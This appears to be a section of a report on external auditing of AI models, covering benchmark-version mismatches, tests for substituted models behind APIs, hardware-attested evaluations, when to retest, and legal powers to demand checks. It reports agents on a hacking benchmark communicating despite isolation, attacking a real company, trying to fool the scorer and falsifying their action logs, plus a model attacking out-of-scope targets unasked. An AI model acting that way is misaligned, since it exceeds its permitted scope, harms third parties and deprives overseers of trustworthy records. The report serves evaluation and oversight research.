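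Developers mainly restrict access because they fear leaks. The weights contain trade secrets and took a huge investment to produce, and a thief could use them without any safeguards. In *Double Blind Evals*, a paper written largely by Google staff, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case where a developer handed over unencrypted frontier weights just so an outside evaluator could keep a benchmark secret.

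Casper and colleagues think developers can manage the risk of leaks. Auditors could run their code on the developer's servers without the weights leaving them, or work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality rules could follow those for financial auditors. Running code on the developer's servers needs care, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues also point out that competitors regularly try to hire a developer's employees, who may be a greater leak risk than auditors.

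Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer could later train on any question sent through its interface, even by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena. The rating was for "an experimental chat version", which differed from the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

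LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons behind its rating of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then ranked the downloadable version, which placed below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. The first rating may have been a fair measure of the experimental version, but it was little guide to the model people could download.

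A developer can also mislead by testing many versions and reporting only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which reported that one company tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published the one that scored highest. Luck inflates the highest of many scores, as in the earlier example of the 20 prompts.

Safeguards can also make the tested version of a model differ from the released one. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

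AISI's figure helps show what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. It doesn't show how often a customer's copy would do the same, and neither do the refusals, because in AISI's test the model attacked without being asked. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test on the system as sold.

An evaluator should therefore record which safeguards were on, along with the system prompt, the tools and an exact identifier for the model. The best identifier is a hash of the weights, a short code that is computed from the weights file and changes if anyone alters that file.

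### Comparing a model's outputs with a reference

An outsider with only an interface can't compute the hash of the model behind it. Companies that resell access may substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that this invalidates any benchmark run through them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked 24 unofficial endpoints (network addresses that serve a model) and found that some sold "GPT-5" but returned answers that looked more like those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

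Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect such changes by collecting answers to the same prompts from the endpoint, $Q$, and from a trusted copy of the model, $P$. If $k(y,y')$ is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, the distance between the two sources is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)].$$

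When both sources are the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, so $D$ is about zero. To see how large $D$ could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate $D$ each time. If the real $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester counts the sources as different.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time (the median across cases) and light fine-tuning more than half the time. In summer 2024, the researchers checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

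That doesn't mean 11 providers were cheating. Honest providers use different sampling settings, penalties for repetition and hidden system prompts, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It runs each answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising the answer is compared with what the model would normally write:

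$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise expected if the model itself chose that token. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, until the $z$ values balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still have $z$ above 3. A higher count than legitimate settings would produce suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

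The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes on a GPU. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method, detected nothing when the company calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation.

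In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. API-TAIL never detected a 10% substitution there, even with 400 requests. This failure is serious because evaluators particularly need to detect a switch between successive releases, after which an old test result may no longer apply.

API-TAIL also needs the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) avoids the need for weights by comparing new answers with stored ones. Its 250-request test separated the genuine model from a complete replacement in all 240 pairings of 16 models, including pairs of Claude models. An evaluator could store answers during the original test and use them to check the released system later, although a partial replacement would be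 harder to catch.

These tests show only that two sets of answers look alike on the chosen prompts. Outsiders can run a stricter check if the provider shares the random seed it used for sampling. *DiFR* (2025) explains that knowing the seed removes almost all the randomness from the output, which makes a substitute much easier to detect.

### Tests attested by secure hardware

An attested test gives direct evidence of which model ran. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure has five steps:

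1. The enclave starts, and the chip computes a hash of the software in it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and confirm that the hash matches software they both accept.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both have agreed to.
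5. The chip signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code to the score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts the record in a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log. This would have exposed the mismatch in the Maverick case, because two versions of a model have different hashes.

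Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model on an ordinary processor at about 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of the GPU, but this leaves out the enclave's overhead, which raises the ratio to about 48. The team also had to compress the model to make it fit, so the signed result applied to a weaker model than the original, scoring 51.4% on MMLU compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

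Newer GPUs have largely removed the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and didn't measure the time needed to start and verify the enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users on an older GPU and advises measuring the overhead separately for each model.

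In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a leading developer's proprietary model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and Google didn't see their prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and AISI had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

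The prompts tested the model's response to harmful requests, so the pilot didn't measure what it can do at its best. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. They also note that outsiders couldn't inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own service verified the signatures, so the evaluators still had to trust the company to some extent. Even a perfect attestation would only confirm that this model got this score on this test, not that the evaluators used a good harness or enough tokens.

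In its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks for ways to verify that a system is running exactly the approved weights.

### When to test again

A claim based on a signed score can go out of date even if the weights haven't changed and the score is still correct. One cause is a new harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. If a harness greatly raises scores on one kind of task, evaluators should repeat any test whose result was close to a capability threshold.

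Cheaper compute has a similar effect because an attacker can afford more attempts. If an attack succeeds 0.2% of the time and the attacker can afford 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 18%. At a tenth of the price, the same money buys 1,000 tries and the chance rises to 86%. A developer can plan for this by stating the price of compute at which its claim would fail.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its earlier test scores no longer strictly apply. The effects can reach beyond the subject of the training. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on program code, its continuations of Wikipedia text changed enough for their test to detect. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed most of a model's safety training. A developer that offers fine-tuning to customers therefore has to retest the model's abilities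 and safeguards.

A new tool may let a model complete a task it failed before. For example, testing an agent without internet access doesn't show what it would do with a search engine. To limit the work, evaluators can first repeat the tasks where transcripts show that a missing tool stopped the model.

Between full tests, an outsider can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This is cheap, but a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, so outsiders should investigate an alarm before announcing that the model has changed. The check also can't detect a better harness or a lower price, since neither changes the model's answers.

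### What the logs revealed after an incident

An incident calls for new tests and a review of what the old ones missed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, when hundreds of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

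A benchmark score records whether each agent completed its task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found several things that such a score can't show:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Some tasks were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.
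- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.
- The agents reached milestones together that METR thinks similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone.

These findings make the usual interpretation of a score less reliable. The statistical methods in the previous section assume independent attempts, but these agents shared information. An agent may have failed because it gave up its own chance of success to help the others. Tests of single agents may also underestimate what a large group can do, although METR cautions that it is hard to know how much the cooperation helped.

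The logs weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. METR saw only small attempts at this but couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones. Developers therefore need to keep logs where the agents can't change them.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions, which didn't include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, which had taken part in the incident, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent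 investigation*.

### Who can demand a check

OpenAI chose to let METR investigate and could have refused. METR admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that the law should require investigations of serious incidents.

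The European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand a check. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require documents from a developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that doesn't provide it.

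Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits of AI developers. How useful an audit rule is depends heavily on the access it guarantees auditors. Casper and colleagues found that calls for audits often don't specify this access. If a rule doesn't specify it either, a developer could comply by offering little more than the public interface.

Other checks depend on the developers' consent. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this.

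Embedded evaluators could see reasoning traces, internal test results and unreleased models, which customers never see. But a promise of access doesn't give outsiders a legal right to it, and evaluators who see the evidence may not be free to publish it, as METR's study of Anthropic's internal data showed. An agreement with embedded evaluators should therefore specify what they may see, what they may publish and who settles disagreements.
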